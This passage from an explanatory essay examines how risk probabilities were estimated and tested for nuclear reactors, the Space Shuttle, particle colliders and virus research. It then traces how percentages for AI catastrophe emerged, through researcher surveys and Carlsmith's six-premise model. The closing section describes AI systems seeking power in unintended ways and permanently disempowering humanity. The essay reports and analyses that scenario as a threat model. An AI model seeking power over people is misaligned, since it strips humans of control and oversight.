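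The NRC still runs the programme. According to its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page, an event generally counts as a precursor if its conditional core damage probability, or the increase in that probability due to broken equipment, is at least 1 in a million. At 1 in 10,000 it is "important", and at 1 in 1,000 it is "significant" and goes into the agency's reports to Congress. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. The low count is only mildly reassuring because one more bad event could outweigh dozens of small ones.

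Precursor scores also depend on the risk models they are supposed to check. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) reports that the NRC's models missed 30% of the non-negligible American precursors between 2000 and 2010.

### Counting meltdowns

After Fukushima, several researchers ignored the models and divided the number of accidents by the number of reactor-years. Siu and colleagues collected the results, including two sets by Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and one by Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence. Nuclear Monitor's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments* adds a count by the physicist He Zuoxiu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

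| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| He, 2013 | 23 | 14,767 | 1 in 640 |
| Cochran, 2011 | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Cochran, 2011, boiling-water reactors with two older types of containment | 3 | 1,900 | 1 in 630 |
| Cochran, 2012 | 6 | 15,400 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Wheatley and colleagues, 2018 | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Lelieveld and colleagues, 2012 | 4 | 14,500 | 1 in 3,600, which they adjusted to 1 in 5,000 |

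Most of the disagreement is about what counts as a meltdown, since the reactor-years hardly differ, apart from Cochran's separate count for boiling-water reactors. Cochran's eleven included the Sodium Reactor Experiment, a small American test reactor, and two accidents at Saint-Laurent in France. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) leaves out experimental reactors because they were small, and treats the French accidents as precursors. One of the French accidents melted about 50 kilograms of fuel in a core of more than 100 tonnes. Another of Cochran's eleven, at Greifswald in East Germany, overheated some fuel without melting it. His longer list included 17 accidents that he attributed to human error. Without them his figure would be 1 in 2,461, but he kept them because nobody can eliminate human error.

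These counted frequencies are between 4 and about 30 times the median calculated frequency for American reactors. Siu and colleagues found recent estimates for 61 of those reactors, covering accidents that start inside or outside the plant. The estimates ranged from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with a median of about 1 in 20,000.

If the average meltdown rate were 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, we would expect 0.75 meltdowns in 15,000 reactor-years, and five or more would occur by chance about 1 time in 900. But that calculation assumes the meltdowns were independent, and the three at Fukushima had the same cause. Counting them as one accident leaves three accidents, and the chance of three or more is about 1 in 25. The record is still evidence against a worldwide average of 1 in 20,000, but much weaker evidence.

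Under the gamma-Poisson rule, five meltdowns in 15,000 reactor-years move the confident prior to 6/35,000, or about 1 in 5,800, which is still only roughly half the counted frequency of 1 in 3,000. The same record moves the diffuse prior to 5.1/17,000, or about 1 in 3,300, which is close to the count.

M. V. Ramana, a physicist at Princeton University, made the case against the calculations in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* five weeks after the tsunami. Ramana pointed to two reactor makers. Areva had claimed one core-damage accident in 1.6 million years for its EPR design, and Westinghouse one core melt in about 2 million years for its AP1000. Before Chernobyl, the head of safety at the International Atomic Energy Agency had said that a serious loss of coolant in reactors of that type was "practically impossible". (Chernobyl actually began with a runaway surge of power, so the remark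 shows that he was worried about the wrong accident as much as that he misjudged a probability.)

Ramana also objected on theoretical grounds. Following Nancy Leveson of MIT and her collaborators, he argued that risk studies describe an accident as a chain of events, which leaves out the feedback and indirect effects that cause many accidents in complex systems. The studies also represent human actions badly. Ramana expected severe accidents to be far more frequent than calculated, but conceded that there had been too few for reliable predictions.

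This is a strong criticism of treating a vendor's figure as a measured fact. But all five meltdowns happened in much older designs, so it does not establish the right figure for an EPR. By the 3/n rule, confirming Areva's number would take nearly 5 million reactor-years without an accident.

In 2015, Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette tried to learn more from the historical record by including smaller accidents. According to Nuclear Monitor, their study covered 174 accidents since 1946 at power plants, uranium mines and fuel factories that had killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage. The accident rate fell from the late 1970s and again after Chernobyl, and the median damage fell by a factor of about 3.5 after Three Mile Island.

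The worst accidents did not fit the statistical distribution of the smaller ones, and the researchers called them "dragon kings". They estimated a 50% chance of another accident on the scale of Fukushima or worse within 50 years, and of one on the scale of Three Mile Island or worse within 10, but stressed how uncertain these figures were. If they were right about the extremes, a fall in the number of small accidents is poor evidence that a catastrophe has become less likely.

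### Unlike plants and changing plants

The NRC's reply grew out of a project that Commissioner George Apostolakis began in 2013 to answer the critics. Siu and colleagues object to pooling data from plants that change over time and differ in, for example, the number and position of their emergency generators and the earthquakes and floods they face. The agency's staff gave the same answer in 2015 to a member of the public who wanted them to use the worldwide frequency in renewing the licence of Davis-Besse in Ohio. Siu and colleagues do accept that a large gap between counted and calculated frequencies can prompt analysts to re-examine their usual methods.

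The NRC was right about Davis-Besse, because one can infer little about one plant from a worldwide average. The argument is weaker as a defence of risk studies in general. A pooled record measures the average across its plants, however different they are, so if the calculated frequency for every plant were correct, meltdowns would occur at the average of those frequencies. Differences between plants can explain the gap only if the plants without a published American risk study were much more dangerous than those with one.

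Some of them probably were. The United States has had one meltdown in about 3,840 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one was about 17%, so a single meltdown is not surprising. Soviet reactors of the Chernobyl type had a very different design, and people still argue about whether Chernobyl belongs in the count. Leaving out Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union removes that accident and about 2,300 reactor-years. If Fukushima again counts as one accident, two accidents remain, and the chance of at least two at the same rate is about 1 in 8. The evidence against the calculated figures therefore depends heavily on which reactors are included and how accidents are counted, and reasonable people disagree about both.

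Changes to the plants are a harder problem. After every major accident, owners and regulators fix the weaknesses it exposed, so the record comes from plants that have since changed. With the diffuse prior, Three Mile Island raised the estimate to about 1 in 2,200. If the repairs then removed nine-tenths of the risk, the estimate would be 1 in 22,000, slightly lower than before the accident. But it is hard to know whether they removed nine-tenths or only half, which would leave the estimate at 1 in 4,400.

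The industry can use this argument after every accident. If analysts stop counting an accident once its cause has been fixed, no accident can raise the estimate for long. Repairs make the same accident less likely to happen again, but they do little about routes to a meltdown that nobody has recognised yet. Each new kind of accident is evidence about how many of those routes remain. The fairly steady counts support this concern. Kaiser, who treated Fukushima as one accident, estimated the frequency separately for 1979, 1986 and 2011 and got quite similar answers.

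Precursors offer a better test of the repairs because there are enough of them to compare periods. Wheatley and colleagues made that comparison in 2018 and reached a more favourable conclusion than Wheatley and Sornette had in 2015. In the United States, the estimated frequency of core damage fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. Wheatley and colleagues thought the precursors supported current risk studies that put the frequency at American plants below 1 in 10,000, and perhaps as low as 1 in 100,000 for plants with good safety systems and little exposure to natural hazards.

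They also compared regions. The table separates the contribution of the major accidents from that of all the other precursors.

| Region | Reactor-years | Other precursors, per 10,000 reactor-years | Added by major accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, whole record | 4,300 | 2.5 | 2.3 (Three Mile Island) |
| United States since 1980 | 3,440 | 0.6 | None |
| Northern and Western Europe, and Canada | 5,500 | 1.1 | None |
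| Japan, South Korea and India | 2,800 | 1.4 | 12.1 (Fukushima) |
| Eastern Europe and former Soviet Union | 2,300 | 4.8 | 4.3 (Chernobyl) |

The figures for countries outside the United States are rough because the researchers had to convert scores on an international severity scale into probabilities. The American figures rest on the NRC's own risk models, so the precursor scores could omit any accident route that the models omit. The four authors, one of whom worked at a Swiss nuclear plant, acknowledged that their method might not capture rare accidents worse than the plants were designed for. The row for Japan, South Korea and India illustrates this limitation, because an analyst who had looked only at the other precursors would have rated those countries about as safe as Western Europe.

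Wheatley and colleagues took 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year as a cautious core-damage frequency for Western reactors and $100 billion as the average cost of an accident. The expected cost is then $10 million per reactor-year, or about 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, several times less than the comparable harm from fossil fuels. With the counted frequency of 1 in 3,000, it would be about three times as high.

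### Floods, earthquakes and neighbouring reactors

Analysts had known since 1975 that a total loss of electric power was an important route to a core melt, so Fukushima, like Three Mile Island, followed a general route they had already identified. Risk studies handled the cause, a tsunami, less well. Siu and colleagues rate the methods for accidents that start inside a plant as more mature than those for some external hazards, such as tsunamis. Analysts can estimate a pump's failure rate from data on thousands of pumps, but they have to estimate the largest wave to expect at one stretch of coast from a short and patchy record.

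A list of ordinary incidents also understates the importance of external causes. In the Wheatley and colleagues database, only about 13% of the power-plant events that weakened protection against core damage began outside the main parts of the plant, a category that includes failures of the electricity grid. Yet external events caused three of the five meltdowns. A large earthquake or flood is rare, but it can disable the outside power lines, backup generators and cooling pumps together.

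The other plants on the same coast show how much depended on local details. Onagawa was the closest to the epicentre, but Nuclear News' *Natural disasters lead to nuclear emergency at Japan’s Fukushima Daiichi* (2011) reports that the tsunami did not significantly affect it and that its operators shut it down quickly. Fukushima Daini, about 10 kilometres south of Daiichi, was flooded, but one of its four outside power lines survived, so the operators kept control and saved all four reactors. These cases are the best support for the NRC's point about differences between plants. They also make the risk harder to calculate, because an analyst would have had to predict the height of the water at each site and which power line would survive.

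American regulation had similar gaps. In May 2011 a report from then-Representative Markey's office criticized the NRC for not updating its earthquake requirements, although newer geological evidence implied a much higher chance of core damage. The Nation's *Cold Comfort at Senate Nuclear Safety Hearing* reported that Fukushima's backup batteries had lasted eight hours, while the American standard was four. Apostolakis told the senators that the agency had to act on this but he was not sure how. Gregory Jaczko, the NRC's chairman, said the likelihood of a similar accident in the United States was "very, very small".

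Fukushima also exposed a weakness in stating risk per reactor-year, because operators at Daiichi had to deal with several failing reactors at once. People living near a plant care about the chance of an accident anywhere on the site, and about how much worse the accident would be if it spread.

The same dependence makes the counted frequencies less certain than they look. From Cochran's six accidents, Siu and colleagues calculated a 90% range of about 2 to 7 in 10,000 per reactor-year. That calculation treats the three meltdowns at Daiichi as independent. Counting them as one leaves four accidents, and the same formula then gives about 0.9 to 5 in 10,000. The bottom of that range is slightly below the highest calculated frequency for an American plant.

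## The Space Shuttle, particle colliders and virus research

Reactor analysts could compare their risk estimates with a few meltdowns and thousands of smaller incidents. NASA lost a Space Shuttle on its 25th flight, so it learned much sooner how wrong its estimates were. Physicists who estimate the chance that a particle collider will destroy the Earth can't learn from accidents. Virologists can learn a little, because laboratory workers catch infections by accident, but the records of these infections are poor.

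### The Space Shuttle

The AEC had wanted a probability because it expected a reassuring one, but NASA's early calculations gave such a small chance of mission success that the agency turned away from PRA, according to Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001). By 1985 NASA officials described their avoidance of PRA as a difference in philosophy. They wrote in a safety analysis for a spacecraft carrying plutonium that crewed programmes relied on "engineering judgment" rather than numerical probability, and that the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

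The Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. If management was right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose one.

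Feynman preferred to start from the record of past flights. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature design, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. But each Shuttle had two solid-fuel rockets, which doubled the risk.

Estimates for the main engines varied just as widely. The manufacturer's engineers put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at 1 in 300, and their managers at 1 in 100,000. Feynman noted that the engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three of those failures in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds, enough for 500 engine flights, would bring at least one more surprise. This gave a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per flight, not counting known but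 unsolved problems.

NASA also had precursors, but its officials treated them as evidence of safety. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several flights. In one case the erosion was a third as deep as the cut that made a seal fail in tests, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. Nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one.

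One accident was enough to discredit management's figure. If the risk was 1 in 100,000 per flight, as management claimed, the chance of losing a Shuttle within 25 flights was 1 in 4,000. A risk of 1 in 100 per flight made that chance 22%, about 900 times higher. Three Mile Island was much weaker evidence against the reactor estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, because an accident by then was only about 16 times more likely if the risk was 1 in 1,000.

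The engineers had been too optimistic as well. NASA's safety office in Houston later recalculated the risk of the early flights as 1 in 9 on each of the first nine and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, according to collectSPACE. At those rates, NASA should have expected two or three losses in 25 flights, and it had a 7% chance of completing the first 24 safely. These figures also come from a model, and its analysts already knew which parts had failed. But they are consistent with the record, since 25 flights at those rates would produce no more than one loss about a quarter of the time.

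*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used the same kind of model to track the risk over 30 years. The risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with the main causes. It fell sharply after *Challenger* and again after the loss of *Columbia* in 2003. The overall reduction was almost a factor of ten, so a starting risk of 1 in 9 gives a final risk of nearly 1 in 90. The engineers' estimate was therefore about right for the last Shuttle flights but ten times too low for the flights they were estimating.

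By 2004 the fleet had lost two Shuttles and 14 people in 113 flights, according to *NASA Works to Lower Shuttle, ISS Flight Risk* (2004). It lost no more before NASA retired it in 2011, after 135 flights. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) gained credibility at NASA over the program's history. NASA took it up again after *Challenger*, first to judge proposed upgrades. Managers later used it in flight readiness reviews and for decisions during flights, according to *Use of PRA in Shuttle Decision Making Process*, a NASA presentation.

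### Particle colliders

A particle collider smashes particles together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that the collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a clump of "strange matter" that would convert all the ordinary matter around it. Physicists replied that cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions, many at much higher energies, and have not destroyed the Moon or the stars. In 1999 an influential analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven used this argument to put the risk from strange matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

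Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a figure like this is the probability of disaster *if the argument behind it is sound*. Let X be the disaster and A the argument being sound. The probability that people care about is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a safety report puts the risk at 1 in a billion, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw. Suppose also that the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if the argument were flawed. Then

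P(X) = (10^-9 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 10^-6, or 1 in a million.

This is a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a smaller reported figure would barely change it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in which Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on collider safety, spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. Using 10^-40 instead of 10^-9 in the formula lowers the result by only 0.1%.

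Ord and colleagues had some evidence for the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, and one estimate from a statistical model is that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The RHIC argument also had about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

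In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if collisions often destroyed planets, anyone able to consider the question would be on a planet that had survived.

The probability of disaster if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and the answer depends heavily on it. The table varies only this number and keeps the other two from the example.

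| Assumed risk if the argument is flawed | Combined risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

A flawed argument for safety is not evidence of danger. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the RHIC argument, they got a limit of 1 in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original. Ord and colleagues admitted that nobody knew how high the risk would be if a safety argument was flawed, so they asked how low it would have to be for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, which was about to start. If society would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a flaw was only 1 in 10,000, then with 6.5 billion lives at stake the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought anyone claiming this needed a substantive reason. Many physicists would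 say they had one, since nothing in known physics suggests that the LHC is dangerous. The formula is therefore a good reason to distrust a figure like 10^-9, but it can't provide a better estimate.

Some readers objected that the argument would make even dropping a pencil seem dangerous, because nobody can completely rule out that it will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answered that *not* dropping the pencil seems equally likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also accepted that their own argument might be flawed. But even someone who gives it only a 10% chance of being right should raise a risk estimate of 1 in a billion to about 1 in 10 million.

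The best remedy they found was to add independent arguments. A 2008 analysis of black holes at the LHC, which Mangano co-wrote, had three:

- Several theories predict that tiny black holes would evaporate at once.
- If they did not, they could be harmless when cosmic rays made them but dangerous in a collider only if they shed their electric charge quickly, which current physics makes unlikely.
- If both of those arguments failed, the black holes would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

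All three arguments would have to fail before there was any danger. Having three helps less if they share a weakness, such as relying on the same mistaken theory of gravity, just as backup pumps help less if one fault can disable them all. The analysis did not give a probability.

The correction matters much less for reactors, whose calculated risks are larger. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the *Reactor Safety Study*'s 1 in 20,000 rested on a serious mistake, and that the true frequency in that case was 1 in 1,000. The combined figure is about 1 in 6,900, roughly three times the original. The same formula would raise a number as small as GE's 1 in 400 trillion for a failed shutdown by a much larger factor.

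### Virus research

In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory in the Netherlands had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals, in this case ferrets. The natural virus kills about 60% of people with known infections but does not pass easily from person to person. Fouchier said he hoped such experiments would help scientists prepare for a pandemic, but critics thought they might cause one. In October 2014, after several safety lapses at government laboratories, the US government paused funding for research of this kind.

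Two supporters of the pause, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), soon estimated the risk in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They used American records for 2004 to 2010, which listed four accidental infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at high-containment laboratories, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Models of an escaped flu virus gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infection would spread widely. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does this work.

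Lipsitch and Inglesby called their calculation illustrative and listed reasons why the result might be too high or too low. It also contained an error of the kind that Ord and colleagues had warned about. Its lowest death toll for such a pandemic was 2 million, but its inputs (24% of 7 billion people infected, 1% of whom die) give about 17 million.

Fouchier started from the same records in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) and concluded that his laboratory would cause an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million. The table breaks this difference down into Fouchier's adjustments, with the objections from Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015).

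| Fouchier's adjustment | Reduces the risk by a factor of | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counted only viral infections, and used a rate per person for his ten staff | 14 | No evidence that virus laboratories have fewer accidents |
| Airtight cabinets, protective clothing, training, working in pairs | 10 | An arbitrary number |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 | The recorded infection rate already reflects vaccines and drugs |
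| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Same objection |
| Vaccinated and treated staff give off less virus | 100 | Probably 5 to 8 |
| Quarantine after an exposure | 100 | An arbitrary number |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, so less infectious in people | 2 | Contradicts the reason for doing the experiments |

Fouchier was right that his laboratory had better protection than an average one, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that a full assessment should allow for it. But he had no data for some of the largest factors. He also started with a statistical mistake. Because the records showed no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, he took the rate to be below 1 in 2,044, but by the 3/n rule the 95% upper limit is 3 in 2,044, or about 1 in 680. That is close to the 1 in 511 that Lipsitch and Inglesby had used, so leaving out the bacterial infections should have made little difference.

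More seriously, Fouchier multiplied the factors as if the safeguards were independent. Drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. Together they reduce his estimate by a factor of 500. If one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, they reduce it by a factor of only about 10, and the estimate rises fiftyfold. One review of laboratory infections found no direct cause for most of them, so more than one in ten may go unnoticed. Some accidents also bypass the safeguards. In all three of the recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff had sent dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory because they thought it was harmless.

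Lipsitch and Inglesby's argument about ferrets also applies to the benefits of the research. If a virus adapted to ferrets probably won't spread between people, the experiment is safer but reveals less about which natural viruses could cause a pandemic. Both sides had a stake in the answer, since Fouchier's research depended on lifting the pause and his critics had already called for a pause.

### What the government did with the numbers

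The National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific $1.1 million for an independent assessment, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk* reports that Gryphon estimated one laboratory-acquired infection every 3 to 8.5 years across American influenza and coronavirus laboratories, and that about 1 in 250 of these infections would lead to a pandemic. These figures imply one pandemic every 750 to 2,100 years. Lipsitch and Inglesby had estimated a higher risk, mostly because they put the chance of spread at 1 in 20 or more.

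Gryphon's analysts did not want people to rely on the total. In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Rocco Casagrande (2016) described the assessment as comparative, measuring how much altering a virus changed the risk of working with it. He later told Undark that the team had discussed absolute risk only because it had to, and that it had explained why doing so was "a bad idea". The United States had no standard system for recording laboratory accidents and near misses, so the analysts had little data on human error.

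The report had over a thousand pages, and reviewers had the same trouble with it as the Lewis panel had with Rasmussen's. Klotz had less than a month to comment, so he read only the chapter on accidents closely (*A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, 2015). The risk expert Baruch Fischhoff called the report conscientious but "essentially unauditable". Readers also took different numbers from it. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites it for an annual chance of between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the lower figure is less than a twentieth of the one implied by Undark's account. Casagrande came to think that a two-page report might have had more influence, because people could find support for almost any position in such a long one.

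The government's biosecurity advisers used the assessment in their recommendations of May 2016, and the NIH resumed funding the following year. Officials now had to review the risks and benefits of each proposal, but because they did this in private, outsiders could not tell whether any number affected a decision. Daniel Rozell, who studies science policy, wondered whether the exercise had been a "fig leaf" for a decision already made.

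In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend the research again. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) then banned federal funding for work that could have any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, if the consequences for society could be serious. Its definition covers experiments with a "substantial risk" of such an outcome but does not quantify the phrase. Scientists must still submit a risk-benefit assessment for borderline projects, and a new independent body will review them.

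The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter rules, thought the policy could be either too lax or too strict in practice, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The government decided what to ban without a quantitative assessment, which Lipsitch had asked for twelve years earlier to guide such decisions.

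### Which estimates recovered

The Shuttle failed often enough for NASA to learn which estimates were wrong, although NASA didn't get a believable figure for the first flights until it no longer needed one. Management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 never regained credibility, but probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) did, and more completely than in the reactor industry, because the accidents supported its high estimates of total risk as well as its usefulness for finding weaknesses.

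Years of safe running are only weak evidence that a collider's risk of causing a disaster is as low as 1 in a billion, and a disaster would leave nobody to correct the estimate. The safety argument for RHIC improved because two people reread it and found a mistake. Confidence in colliders now depends on several separate arguments for safety, and the very small probabilities are no easier to believe than before.

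Risk estimates for virus research can be checked against some real accidents, but people disagree about the most important cases. SARS viruses have escaped from laboratories at least five times in about 20 years, which makes Fouchier's estimate of billions of years hard to believe for laboratories in general. None of those escapes caused a pandemic. Some scientists think a laboratory accident caused the 1977 flu epidemic, and some suspect that one caused Covid-19, but neither question is settled, so analysts can't simply add these cases to the count. Neither side's estimate has won general acceptance.

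Better records may improve estimates of laboratory risk. In August 2026 the NIH (2026) proposed that the institutions it funds report every suspected laboratory infection and every incident in a high-containment laboratory. The current rules cover only research with genetically engineered material, while the draft also covers natural pathogens. With these reports, analysts could estimate much more accurately how often laboratory workers become infected, but they would still have very little evidence on how often one infection starts a pandemic.

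## How AI catastrophe came to have percentages

Analysts have no record of AI catastrophes to count, and an AI system has no pumps or valves whose failure rates they could look up. Every percentage people quote for AI catastrophe is therefore a judgement. Researchers began polling AI specialists for such judgements in 2012. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split the question into six steps, assigned a probability to each and multiplied the probabilities. The following year the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and people with good forecasting records compared their estimates. Well-known researchers and executives also announce their own numbers, usually without explaining how they reached them.

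### Polling the people who build AI

Müller and Bostrom polled members of a Greek AI association, the 100 most-cited authors in AI, and people at two conferences for *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016). On average, respondents saw about a one-in-three chance that machines far more intelligent than people would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. "Bad" could mean much less than extinction, so later surveys asked about extinction more directly.

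The best-known surveys of AI researchers are by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, who ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, for which the team wrote to everyone it could find who had published at six leading venues in 2022. It reached 18,459 working email addresses and offered $50 for a reply. The invitation did not mention risk. In all, 2,778 people (15%) replied.

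Nearly all of them answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly all also answered a more general question. For that one, they had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
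|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Will they do so within 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Will human inability to control AI cause it? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Will the outcome be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"? | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The medians and means differ because the researchers disagreed so widely. The middle 90% of answers to the first question ran from 0% to 70%, and the high answers pull up the mean. A journalist can truthfully report either the median, which describes a typical researcher's answer, or the mean, which treats every answer as equally likely to be right. Treating the answers that way is hard to justify when some researchers say 0% and others 70%.

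The answers also contradict each other. Extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any cause, yet the researchers asked about loss of control gave higher numbers on average. Different people answered the two questions, but chance alone would produce a gap this large between the means less than 1 time in 100, and the 2022 round had the same pattern. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

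The mean answer to the general question was lower, probably because respondents also had to assign probabilities to four other outcomes. Otherwise it should have been higher, because "extremely bad" is, if anything, a broader category than extinction or disempowerment, and respondents had to assume that very capable AI would arrive.

Wording can matter far more than this. In a related study, college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI as almost a million times lower when the researchers first listed the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that a researcher who meant one in a million would more naturally type 0% or 1% than 5%. That is reasonable, but 5% is also a convenient round number for "unlikely, but worth worrying about". The median estimate for extremely bad outcomes was 5%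 in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though the expected date of human-level AI moved from 2060 to 2047 between the last two surveys.

Some critics suspect that worried people were more likely to reply. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions had an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace's best evidence against this is that the median answer was also 5% among respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very intelligent machines. The sample could also be biased in the opposite direction, since people who choose to work on AI may be unusually optimistic about it.

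But if, as Grace's defence implies, people who have barely considered the subject give the same answer as everyone else, their knowledge of AI may not contribute much to that answer. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many experts who were highly skilled in machine learning knew little about the central ideas of AI safety. Skill in training models does not by itself enable someone to forecast their effects on civilisation.

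Other surveys show how much depends on whom one asks and how:

- AI researchers in a 2019 survey gave extremely bad outcomes a median of 2%, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report.
- In a 2022 survey of language researchers, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war.
- The audience at a Harvard event on AI's existential risk gave a mean of 50.5% to a slightly altered version of Grace's first question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).
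- When Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reported on an open question about researchers' worries, extinction was not among the ten most common.

The last result is compatible with Grace's, because a researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about disinformation, which is already here. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. That survey result measures what they want done, which depends on the benefits they expect as well as the danger.

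Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put Grace's question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. In their explanations, 18% of the models' responses referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating published estimates. If so, anyone who cites the models in support of the surveys is partly counting the same opinions twice.

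### Six probabilities multiplied together

A survey answer comes without reasons, so readers can't tell which part of it they disagree with. Carlsmith gave his reasons in a report released in 2021 and later published as *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He asked how likely AI systems were to take power from humanity by 2070 and so cause an existential catastrophe, which Toby Ord had defined as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord had also co-written the paper on flawed arguments for collider safety.

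Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, as reactor analysts do at each fork of an event tree.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands its situation and outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
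| Making such AI safe is much harder than making AI that seeks power in unintended ways but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Losing power in this way is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith therefore put the risk at about 5%. In 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

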